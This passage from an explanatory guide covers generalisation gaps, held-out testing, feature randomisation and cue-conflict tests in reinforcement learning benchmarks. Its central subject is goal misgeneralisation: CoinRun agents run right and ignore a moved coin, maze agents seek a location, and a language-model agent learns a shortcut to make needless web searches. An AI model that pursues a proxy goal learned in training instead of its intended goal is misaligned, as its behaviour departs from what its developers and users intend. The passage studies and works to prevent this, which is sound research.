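| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
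| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN both solved almost every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. The gap between training and test scores fell below two points at 4,000 levels for IMPALA-CNN, while Nature-CNN still had a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels and needed 16,000 to get below two. About a third of the reduction in Nature-CNN's gap came from a ten-point drop in its training score as the number of levels grew, so the gap shrank by more than its score on new levels improved.

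These numbers apply only to CoinRun. When Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on random mazes, in which the agent sees only nearby cells and has to remember the rest, the gap was still almost 12 points with 16,000 training levels. It took 64,000 levels to bring the gap below one point. A builder therefore has to measure a curve like this for each new generator to find out how many training levels are enough.

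Song and colleagues put the two networks in the table at about 600,000 and 622,000 adjustable parameters. The networks differ much more in depth and structure than in size, so their results are not good evidence that bigger networks generalise better. A larger version of IMPALA-CNN, with twice as many channels in each layer, did better still when trained on 500 levels, but the returns diminished beyond that.

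Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They penalised large weights, switched off random units during training (dropout), covered parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles, and rescaled the network's internal signals (batch normalisation). All four helped on new levels, although dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they correct largely the same weakness. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, in runs that lasted twice as long as the standard ones.

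### Procgen's fixed number of levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including a revised CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Testing every new algorithm on many training-set sizes would take too much computation, because a single training run on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor at the hard setting. The benchmark therefore fixes the number of training levels at 500 for the hard setting and recommends 200 for the easy one, where a run takes about three hours. The designers chose 500 because agents begin to generalise near that point, which leaves room for better methods to improve on the baseline. The size of a gap on Procgen therefore depends partly on this choice, and the same algorithm would have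 a smaller gap with 5,000 levels.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent began every episode on the first level and moved on when it succeeded, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, it became competent at the first several levels, and its rising training score looked like real progress. But tests on random sequences of levels showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

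In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found a small gap between training and test scores only because agents played badly on both sets of levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes checking for this by running an agent that acts at random on the same levels. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, trained agents solved about 29% of held-out levels and the random agent about 32%. With more training, the agents solved about 69% of their training levels, against 35% for random play, but their held-out score stayed at about 30%. Most of Keshari's agents trained for less than the usual time, which makes low scores more likely, but Keshari notes that the original Procgen curve for Heist also ends close to the random score.

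Random play is a weak baseline. The Procgen designers also trained agents with the image masked, to measure how well an agent can score without seeing anything. In CoinRun, such an agent earns about 5 of the 10 available points, which means it solves roughly half the levels. This is the same comparison as the no-input agent in the category check. A score of 60% on new CoinRun levels is much less impressive when a blind agent scores about 50%.

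The way an agent picks its actions during the test also affects its score. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw actions at random according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, Keshari found that the same trained agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. A plausible reason is that an agent can get stuck repeating a mistake if it always takes the most likely action. Of the 11 published Procgen codebases that test on held-out levels, nine draw actions at random without explicitly choosing that method in the code that runs the test. A tester who uses different methods for two agents could easily mistake the effect on their scores for a difference in generalisation.

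### Backgrounds and displays that go with progress

The CoinRun curves show that agents overfit to levels, but they don't show which parts of the image the agents overfit to. Song and colleagues found that in *Sonic*, the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures all influenced the policy. The background slides left as Sonic runs right, so its position also indicates how far the agent has come.

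They call this observational overfitting and model it by splitting what the agent sees into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the enemies. The function $f$ displays the state the same way on every level, while $g_\theta$ displays it differently on each level, for example with a new background. The function $h$ combines the two into one observation. During training, either part alone can contain enough information to choose the right action, so an agent trained on one level can earn the same reward by relying on $f$, on $g_\theta$ or on any mixture of them. Only a policy that ignores $g_\theta$ will work unchanged on a new level.

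To isolate the effect, the researchers built artificial tasks in which the levels differed only in $g_\theta$. The simplest was a standard control problem with a linear policy, where $f$ supplied 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ supplied 1,000 irrelevant ones. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. This suggests that a richly decorated arena needs more training levels than a plain one for the same task, though the evidence comes from a very simple model.

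Song and colleagues then hid $f$, so that an agent could succeed only by memorising each level's $g_\theta$. On one such task, Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA-CNN could memorise two but not five, and its larger version couldn't memorise even two. The networks that generalised best on CoinRun were the worst at memorising on this task. Song and colleagues suggest that training steers some network designs towards simpler solutions, but the existing mathematical theory did not predict the pattern well.

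When several networks reach the maximum training score, that score doesn't help in choosing between them. In one experiment, a range of image-recognition networks was trained on 100 CoinRun levels, and most reached the maximum of 10 in training (scores rounded to the nearest half point). Those same networks scored from 3.0 to 6.5 on new levels.

### What to hold out

Testing on new seeds from the same generator is the mildest kind of held-out test. It shows whether an agent can handle new levels like those it trained on, and Kirk and colleagues think it should be the minimum for all reinforcement learning research, including work that isn't about generalisation. But if a generator accepts only a seed, the builder can vary only the number of training levels. They can't request a level with low gravity or an unusually large arena, so a low score can't be traced to any particular change.

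A generator with separate controls for features such as friction and gravity allows more precise tests. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent trained with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range and is usually harder. They see little reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely new values, since nothing in training determines what the agent should do there. They advise designers to control the features of interest directly and use a seed only to generate other details, such as the layout.

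A benchmark can test agents both within and beyond the range of their training settings. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) trains agents on 20 parameter settings, then tests them on 20 new settings within that range ("eval-in") and 20 beyond it ("eval-out"). Separate scores let a reader distinguish an agent that has memorised its training settings from one that handles new settings within the range but fails beyond it.

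A stricter split holds out whole rules. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) does this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a local rule. The agent sees a row of 32 cells. On each turn it flips one cell, and then the rule updates every cell at once, based on each cell's state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns "on" or "off" to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The agent has to switch off the whole row within 32 turns without being told the rule. The rule changes between episodes while the display, actions and goal stay the same, and 30 rules never appear in training.

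Pan trained seven kinds of agent with 20 training seeds each. They succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes on the training rules and in 3.6% to 5.6% on the held-out ones, and every kind dropped by between two and three percentage points. But the agents could barely do the task even on the training rules, so the drop is weak evidence of how a competent agent would handle a new rule. A hand-designed controller that keeps a list of candidate rules, and updates its belief in each one as the row changes, did better, succeeding in 27.3% of episodes on training rules and 20.2% on held-out ones.

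The held-out rules may also be harder. Pan classifies 22 of the 30 as chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns. A planning program that knew the true rule reached 18.7% in the main evaluation, but in a smaller run with one episode for each held-out rule it solved only two of 30, and none of the chaotic ones. Other rules need no skill. Rule 0 switches off every cell whatever the agent does. Rule 128 keeps a cell on only if it and both its neighbours are on, so almost any row soon empties by itself. A slightly larger share of such rules in the training set could alone produce a drop of two or three points. Running a random agent on both sets, as Keshari does for Procgen, would show how much of the difference these easy rules explain.

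The benchmark's distance scores, which measure how many cells are still wrong at the end, don't help settle the matter because the reported figures for one agent, DQN, seem to conflict. Its average on training rules is reported as 0.927, where 1 means every cell is wrong. But 13.2% of its episodes reportedly ended with at most a tenth of the cells wrong, which would limit the average to at most about 0.87.

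### How precise is a test score?

A difference of two or three points may also be chance, because a test set is only a sample of the levels that the generator can produce. If an agent would solve a share $p$ of all levels, and the test uses $m$ independent levels with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. An agent that solves 80% of 500 test levels therefore has a standard error of

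$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Tests of this size are realistic: *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) scores each of its CoinRun agents on 500 unseen levels. With 100 levels the standard error would be 4 points, and with the 10,000 episodes of the original CoinRun experiments it would be 0.4.

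The formula applies to independent levels. Playing 100 levels five times each gives a less precise estimate than playing 500 levels once each, because an agent that fails a level once will often fail it again. Near-copies of a level cause the same problem, so the three variants of an Animal-AI task shouldn't count as three independent tests.

The 1.8 points describe one trained agent. A claim about a training *method* must also allow for variation between training seeds, since the same method produces a somewhat different agent each time. In the CoinRun experiments, the IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 training levels averaged 80.3% on new levels, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points across five runs. That figure includes differences between the training sets, which the researchers drew afresh for each run, as well as about 0.4 points of test error. Removing the test error leaves about 1.0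 point for the training. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so a single run tested on 500 levels would have a total standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

More training runs reduce both parts of the error only if each run gets its own test levels. Five runs, each with 500 new levels, would reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.9 points. If all five agents play the same 500 levels, it could remain as high as 1.8, because an unusually easy set of levels would raise every score. Using the same levels often helps when comparing two methods, because an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores and the effect partly cancels out.

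The choice of held-out levels can decide whether a result counts as significant. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist, using the same trained agents and three different draws of held-out levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equal, ranged from 0.028, which is usually counted as significant, to 0.27, which is not. Keshari recommends fixing the draws and the statistical tests before looking at the results. Selecting the best of many submissions on the same levels adds a further bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky.

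### Cues that appear on both sides of the split

Adding test levels doesn't expose a shortcut if the cue it relies on is present in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that looks for the coin and an equally skilled agent that just runs right have the same gap between training and test scores. The IMPALA-CNN agents with unlimited training levels solved 98.1% of levels in training and 98.3% of new ones, as expected from either kind of agent.

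In the model of Song and colleagues, a background that changes from level to level belongs to $g_\theta$, and an agent that relies on it does worse on new levels. A coin that is always on the right doesn't change between levels, so its position looks like part of $f$, which an agent is supposed to use. The split therefore fails to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that only moves right. To tell them apart, the builder has to change the generator so that the coin's position varies.

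## Randomising the features that should not matter

Randomisation breaks the link between a cue and the right behaviour by varying the cue independently of that behaviour. The builder can start with the category check's table of what an agent can observe, then add whatever the generator keeps fixed. Fixed features are easy to miss because they look like part of the game. For example, few people would think of a coin's position as a cue if the coin were at the far right of every level.

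For every level, the generator draws a value for each feature that doesn't change the best action, independently of the task and the other features. Features that do change the best action, such as gravity, can also vary, as long as the agent can find out their values.

Drawing features separately doesn't guarantee that they are independent in the finished levels. In the arena with a green and a yellow ball, a generator might pick the word ("green" or "yellow") and one of four floor colours (green, yellow, grey or blue) uniformly at random. The builder then adds a filter that discards levels in which the target ball matches the floor, because the ball would be hard to see. This removes two of the eight combinations. A green floor now always means "yellow" and a yellow floor always means "green", and a third of the remaining levels have one of these floors. An agent that reads only the floor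 picks the right ball in $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ of levels. Filters that remove unsolvable levels can have the same effect, so the builder should count the combinations after the last filter has run.

Chance also creates links in small sets. If a coin toss picks between two floor colours, the share of levels in which floor and word match has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. That is 3.5 percentage points for 200 levels and 11 points for 20, so floor and word could match by chance in 14 levels of a hand-made set of 20. Anyone who checks a hundred features will probably find a few with strong accidental links. In a small set, building equal numbers of each combination is safer than tossing coins.

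### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's version of CoinRun, far more levels than agents needed to close the generalisation gap in the original game. The levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

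To test what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall, even though the policy had learned to go right. Finding one shortcut in an agent therefore doesn't rule out others.

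An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often. Their standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that just cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's rate is little evidence of partial success. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy that uses one bit of human feedback to choose between two candidate goals. Even the agent using it reached only 71.70%, so the useful part of the scale is evidently narrow.

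Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline would predict, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour. Either way, the builder needs a baseline for an agent that can't see the goal in order to interpret a score on moved coins.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising 2% of the levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That agent coped with coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

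Mazes needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes a similar maze experiment in which agents always learned a location rather than a feature of the goal, whatever the training method. The paper suggests that position may be easier to learn, that the goal may not stand out, or that the agent's input may represent position more prominently.

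The two games may also differ in how much reward an agent loses by taking the shortcut. An agent that runs past a coin has to turn back to get it, while an agent that goes to the corner of a maze is already close to any cheese in that region. If so, this loss matters more than the amount of variation.

### When reward favours the cue

In the arena, suppose an agent that follows the floor colour picks the right ball in a share $p$ of training levels, and an agent that follows the word picks it in a share $q$. Both agents roll to their chosen ball equally well and earn 1 for the right one, so their average rewards are $p$ and $q$.

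Suppose the floor matches in 95% of levels and the word-reader, which sometimes misreads the word, is right in 90%. The floor-reader earns 0.95 and the word-reader 0.90, so reward favours the floor cue. An agent that uses both sources can't beat 0.95 if their errors are unrelated and it can't tell which readings are doubtful, because whenever the sources disagree, it does best to follow the floor, which is more reliable.

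Now suppose the builder picks the floor by coin toss in a share $r$ of the levels and leaves it matched in the rest. It will still match in half of the randomised levels, so

$$p = 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{and reward favours the word only if} \quad r > 2(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$, the builder has to randomise more than a fifth of the levels. With $q = 0.99$, anything over 2% is enough. Coins are presumably easy to recognise, so CoinRun would be near the second case. If an agent that runs right picks up about half of the moved coins by accident, it loses only about 1% of its reward when 2% of the levels are randomised. That loss seems to have been enough to change what most agents learned.

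But $q$ changes during training. An untrained agent can't read the word, so it guesses right half the time. When its accuracy has improved to 60%, the floor is still the better guide if $p$ is above 0.6. The agent may therefore learn to use the floor first, and after that only the few levels in which the floor indicates the wrong answer give it a reason to learn the word. Full randomisation, with $p = 0.5$, avoids this because following the floor is never better than guessing.

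At $p = 1$, the word-reader can at best match the other agent. If both succeed every time, further training on those levels can't separate them. Which rule the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule that are easiest to learn with its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer cues that involve simpler features or yield reward more often than the real goal. These expected tendencies don't let a builder predict which of several perfect cues an agent will learn.

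A small reward difference may not settle the matter either, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They scale rewards so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which pursuing a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", can cost the agent more than $C$ in true reward. On all the other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the maximum true reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, because

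$$\text{average loss in training} \;\le\; \alpha \times 1 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

If a share $\beta$ of the levels after training are of the high-loss kind, such a policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. When $\beta$ is close to 1, it can lose nearly everything. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, a small share of informative levels (2%) was enough.

### When following the cue costs nothing

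An agent in the arena loses the episode if it follows a misleading floor. But the web-searching agent that Yang and colleagues studied could follow a misleading cue and still answer correctly, so the reward barely penalised the shortcut.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, on the 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems described earlier. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled eight attempts at each question and rewarded only correct final answers. They trained a separate agent for each cue, for 30 steps, with a single training seed. To measure the shortcut, they gave the agent each test problem with and without the cue and calculated the difference between its search rates.

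One experiment varied how reliably the instruction about answer format predicted a factual question. At 100%, every training question with the instruction was factual, while at 50% the instruction carried no information. The table gives the rise in needless searches, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual | DeepMath (hard problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
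|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation fell below 80%. An agent trained without any cue showed rises of 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the small values in the lower rows are probably noise. The sharp drop between 80% and 70% is harder to interpret, because each row is one run with one cue, and another training seed might move it. Yang and colleagues leave open whether other cues or longer training would give the same threshold, so a builder shouldn't treat 80% as a safe level of correlation.

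Comparing $p$ and $q$ would not have led us to expect a shortcut at 80%. A language model can easily tell a factual question from a mathematics problem by reading it, so $q$ must have been close to 1. The agent probably learned the shortcut because searching on a mathematics problem reduced its reward so little that the misleading examples hardly discouraged it from using the cue.

Yang and colleagues then penalised needless searches. The agent earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary for answering the question. With the web-index tag present, the share of school problems on which the agent searched fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. With the answer-format cue, the share of hard problems on which it searched fell from 23.4% to zero.

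This is strong evidence that the penalty stopped the agent from searching on mathematics problems, the behaviour it directly punished, but weaker evidence that the agent learned when a search is needed. The reported tests use mathematics problems, and an agent that had become reluctant to search at all would also do well on them. A test on factual questions that need a search would distinguish these two possibilities. The method also depends on a judge that can identify which steps are necessary. In a simulated arena, the builder often knows this already and can penalise the agent directly for going to the wrong ball first.

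### Features nobody listed

Randomisation only deals with features that somebody thought to vary. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand wall.

A builder could randomise every colour, position and layout in a game and still miss a feature such as the ratio of one object to another. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues put agents in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped agents earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

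One alternative is to have a program search for the levels that expose a shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would earn on a level and what the agent earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average discounted total reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. If an agent always goes to the corner of a maze, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program will generate more of those mazes for the agent to train on, without anyone having to name the cue in advance. In the ideal case, where the agent can observe everything about the level, a policy that matches the best reward on every level has zero regret. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore leaves the agent at most $\varepsilon$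 short of the best reward on any mix of levels.

In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, though they sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy. The search is also limited to levels the generator can produce. If the code always puts the cheese in the corner, there is no high-regret level to find, and the builder still has to notice the fixed feature themselves.

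### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent's own habits can create a cue by the end of training, even in perfectly randomised levels. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. The agent creates the correlation by always behaving in the same way, whereas Langosco and colleagues put it into their levels on purpose.

One of their environments is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal that is visible only at the left-hand end, then moves right to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and loses 1 for reaching the other, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The agent can see where it is and remember earlier observations, so the intended solution is to remember the signal until it reaches the far end.

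Early in training the agent wanders, and its position carries no information about the signal. Eventually it settles on two routes. It moves up at the start when the signal is green and down when it is purple, then follows the shortest path to each goal. An agent on the upper route must now have seen green, so it can forget the signal and carry on to the nearest goal. Measured in the same way as for the floor colour, the information that the route carries about the signal has risen from 0 bits to 1, even though the levels have not changed.

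Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, a notation for setting a variable by force instead of observing it. If $L$ is the agent's final position, then under the settled policy

$$R(L = \text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R(\text{do}(L = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1.$$

An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always gets the reward. If something else puts it there, it may have seen either signal, and it may or may not get the reward.

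To test this, the researchers added ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide from the upper route to the lower one and vice versa. An agent that still remembered the signal could cross back. The PPO agents' scores on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents settled into their routes, while their scores on the original maze stayed high. The agents had stopped remembering the signal, and neither a test on the original maze nor a check of the levels for correlated features would have revealed this.

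Agents trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, did well on both mazes. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which includes many routes from earlier in training. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to the last 10,000, it held only the agent's recent behaviour, and performance on the ice dropped. Random actions also helped. PPO agents no longer deteriorated when a random action replaced their own 20% of the time, and DQN agents with the small store recovered when they kept taking random actions 10% of the time.

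Noise wasn't enough in a second environment, where the agent had to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. In training, the agent always started beside the key, so reaching the far end implied it had the key. The test started it near the door without the key. Random steps would rarely produce that situation, but starting some training episodes further along the corridor would. Too much noise can also change the task. For example, a route along a cliff edge stops being the best one if the agent takes random steps often enough.

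These mazes are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the effect occurs in realistic settings. But they cite consistent results from other researchers, including the agents that relied on the timer in *Sonic*, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several more. A timer tracks the agent's progress through a level only while the agent plays at its usual pace. A builder can look for such habits by disturbing the agent mid-episode, for example by moving it to a different part of the arena it could have reached by itself.

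### Varied levels in separate batches

A collection of levels can look diverse overall even if each batch pairs certain tasks with certain surroundings. The arena with two floor colours began this way, with "green" levels in one batch and "yellow" levels in another. Merging more batches adds variety, but floor colour may still be correlated with the task.

The best evidence comes from robotics. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. The policies it studied learned by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations, without reward. In one simulated test, three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a coke can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

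To measure how varied each sub-dataset is, Xing and colleagues used pretrained image networks to turn the first picture of every episode into a list of numbers, $x$, scaled to length 1. For two pictures $x$ and $x'$ drawn from sub-dataset $D_i$,

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\right]}.$$

The score is 1 if all the pictures are identical, and it rises as they become less alike. The constant $t$ sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar. A companion measure, disparity, uses pairs from different sub-datasets. The robot data had much lower diversity than ordinary image collections, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and the sub-datasets hardly overlapped. A benchmark builder could calculate the same scores from the first frames of each batch of arenas.

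Xing and colleagues also work out how strongly the task $T$ and an irrelevant feature $Z$ are linked when two equally large halves share no tasks and no values of $Z$, and the two are independent within each half. They divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies $H$, which measure how varied $T$ and $Z$ are:

$$\bar I(T;Z) = \frac{2\,I(T;Z)}{H(T)+H(Z)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $T$ and $Z$ within each half. With one task and one camera angle per half, $C = 0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four camera angles per half, each entropy is 2 bits, $C = 8$ and the score falls to a third.

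However, the mutual information itself is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera angle still reveals which half the task came from. Adding variety within each half dilutes the link, but removing it requires overlap between the halves. In Xing and colleagues' simulated tests, which swapped the camera angles between halves, both kinds of change generally reduced shortcuts, although more varied object positions didn't help a policy without language input.

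Adding variety made results worse when the variety was tied to the task. The researchers raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, and one policy's success on the swapped tests fell to zero. A benchmark builder who adds a new background for every new test would make the same mistake.

In a set of demonstrations for a real robot arm, one object always appeared with one camera angle and another with a second angle. After training on these demonstrations, a policy called π0 often followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both angles. They also tried a cheaper remedy, generating artificial images of the original scenes from the other angle. Human judges scored how far the policy relied on the shortcut.

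| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one angle each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object from both angles | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial views from the other angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object weakened the correlation but didn't remove it. If each object had equally many demonstrations, the camera angle would still have given two thirds of a bit of information about the object, down from 1 bit. Weakening the correlation was enough in this case, as it was with the 2% of moved coins. For a battery assembled by several people, the equivalent is to have each of them build some levels in every category, so that no category looks distinctive.

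## Tests in which the cue and the goal disagree

Only someone who controls the training can randomise it, and even a builder who randomised every feature in the table may have missed one. Both builders and outside evaluators can use a cue-conflict test to check a finished agent for one suspected cue. The tester finds two features that always occurred together in training, separates them, and records which one the agent follows and whether it still acts competently.

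### Setting up the conflict

In the arena, suppose the word "green" always came with a blue floor in training, and "yellow" with a grey one. The tester records the word as the goal and the floor as the cue, then builds levels that swap the pairings and change nothing else. An episode can end in three ways: the agent first touches the ball that matches the word, it first touches the ball that went with the floor in training, or time runs out. The shortcut rate is the share of episodes in which the agent first touches the ball that went with the floor.

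The success rate doesn't show how often an agent takes the shortcut. An agent that reaches the right ball in 10% of swapped levels could have a shortcut rate of 90%, if it follows the floor cue to the wrong ball in all the others, or zero, if it wanders without reaching either ball. The tester should also run the agent on the familiar pairings, because an agent that wanders there too has a problem unrelated to the floor.

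The two swapped pairings need separate scores. If an agent always rolls to the green ball when the pairing is unfamiliar, its choice matches the word on "green" levels and the floor on "yellow" ones. Its shortcut rate averages 50% across the two pairings, so it could be mistaken for an agent that switches between following the word and following the floor.

The layout matters as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level $\theta$ distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is not best for the true goal $R$:

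$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

One such policy is enough to satisfy the definition. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner of a maze, and the cheese lies on one of them. The level counts as distinguishing, but an agent that only heads for the corner may still pick up the cheese. A test is better if it uses levels in which every short route to the cue misses the goal, or if it measures how often the agent reaches the goal by accident.

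### A red line or a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind alongside their moved-coin experiment. They trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so its colour and shape always appeared together and its position was unpredictable. For the test, they replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It seemed to have learned to seek the line's colour rather than its shape.

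Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the set-up. The software shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it, so a square in the largest mazes covers only two or three pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished from the agent's view in about half, but the gem vanished in only about a fifth. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

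A short calculation shows how much the vanishing lines could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference. It heads for the visible object if it can see only one, and otherwise picks at random. Since the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, it ends up at the gem in

$$50\% + \tfrac12(80\% - 50\%) = 65\%$$

of them. That is still well below 89%, so the flaw probably exaggerated the preference for the gem without creating it.

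To remove the flaw, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It was always five squares by five, its objects had pure colours and stayed visible after shrinking, and it had no dead ends where one object could block the way to the other. Touching either object ended the episode. The first agent they trained in this maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

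### Measuring preference and competence together

Most of the experiments used 100 agents that differed only in their training seed. Each agent played the same 1,000 held-out levels in every test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then plotted each agent's preference against its average episode length. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while an agent that moves at random takes about 96. Episode length therefore helps distinguish agents that competently pursue something from agents whose choices mean very little.

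The average number of steps can mislead if an agent gets stuck in some levels. Episodes end after 500 steps, so an agent that solves 60% of levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest averages about 200 steps, which is worse than random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but a tester can guard against it by also reporting the median.

As with the moved coins, measuring preference requires a baseline for how often the agent reaches an object by accident. An agent tested with a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so 80% counts as a full preference in that experiment.

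If an agent aims for the gem in a share $g$ of levels, and always has a 20% chance of running into the other object first, it reaches the gem first in a share

$$0.8g + 0.2(1-g) = 0.2 + 0.6g$$

of levels. The useful part of the scale runs from 20% to 80%, and a score of 65% means that the agent aimed for the gem about three quarters of the time. A score well above 80% suggests that it steers *around* the other object. Some agents trained on a red line did this when the alternative was a blue or green line, perhaps because they took those lines for walls. The 20% figure applies to small mazes, where accidents are common, and a tester would have to measure it again for larger ones.

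### Seeing yellow through one channel

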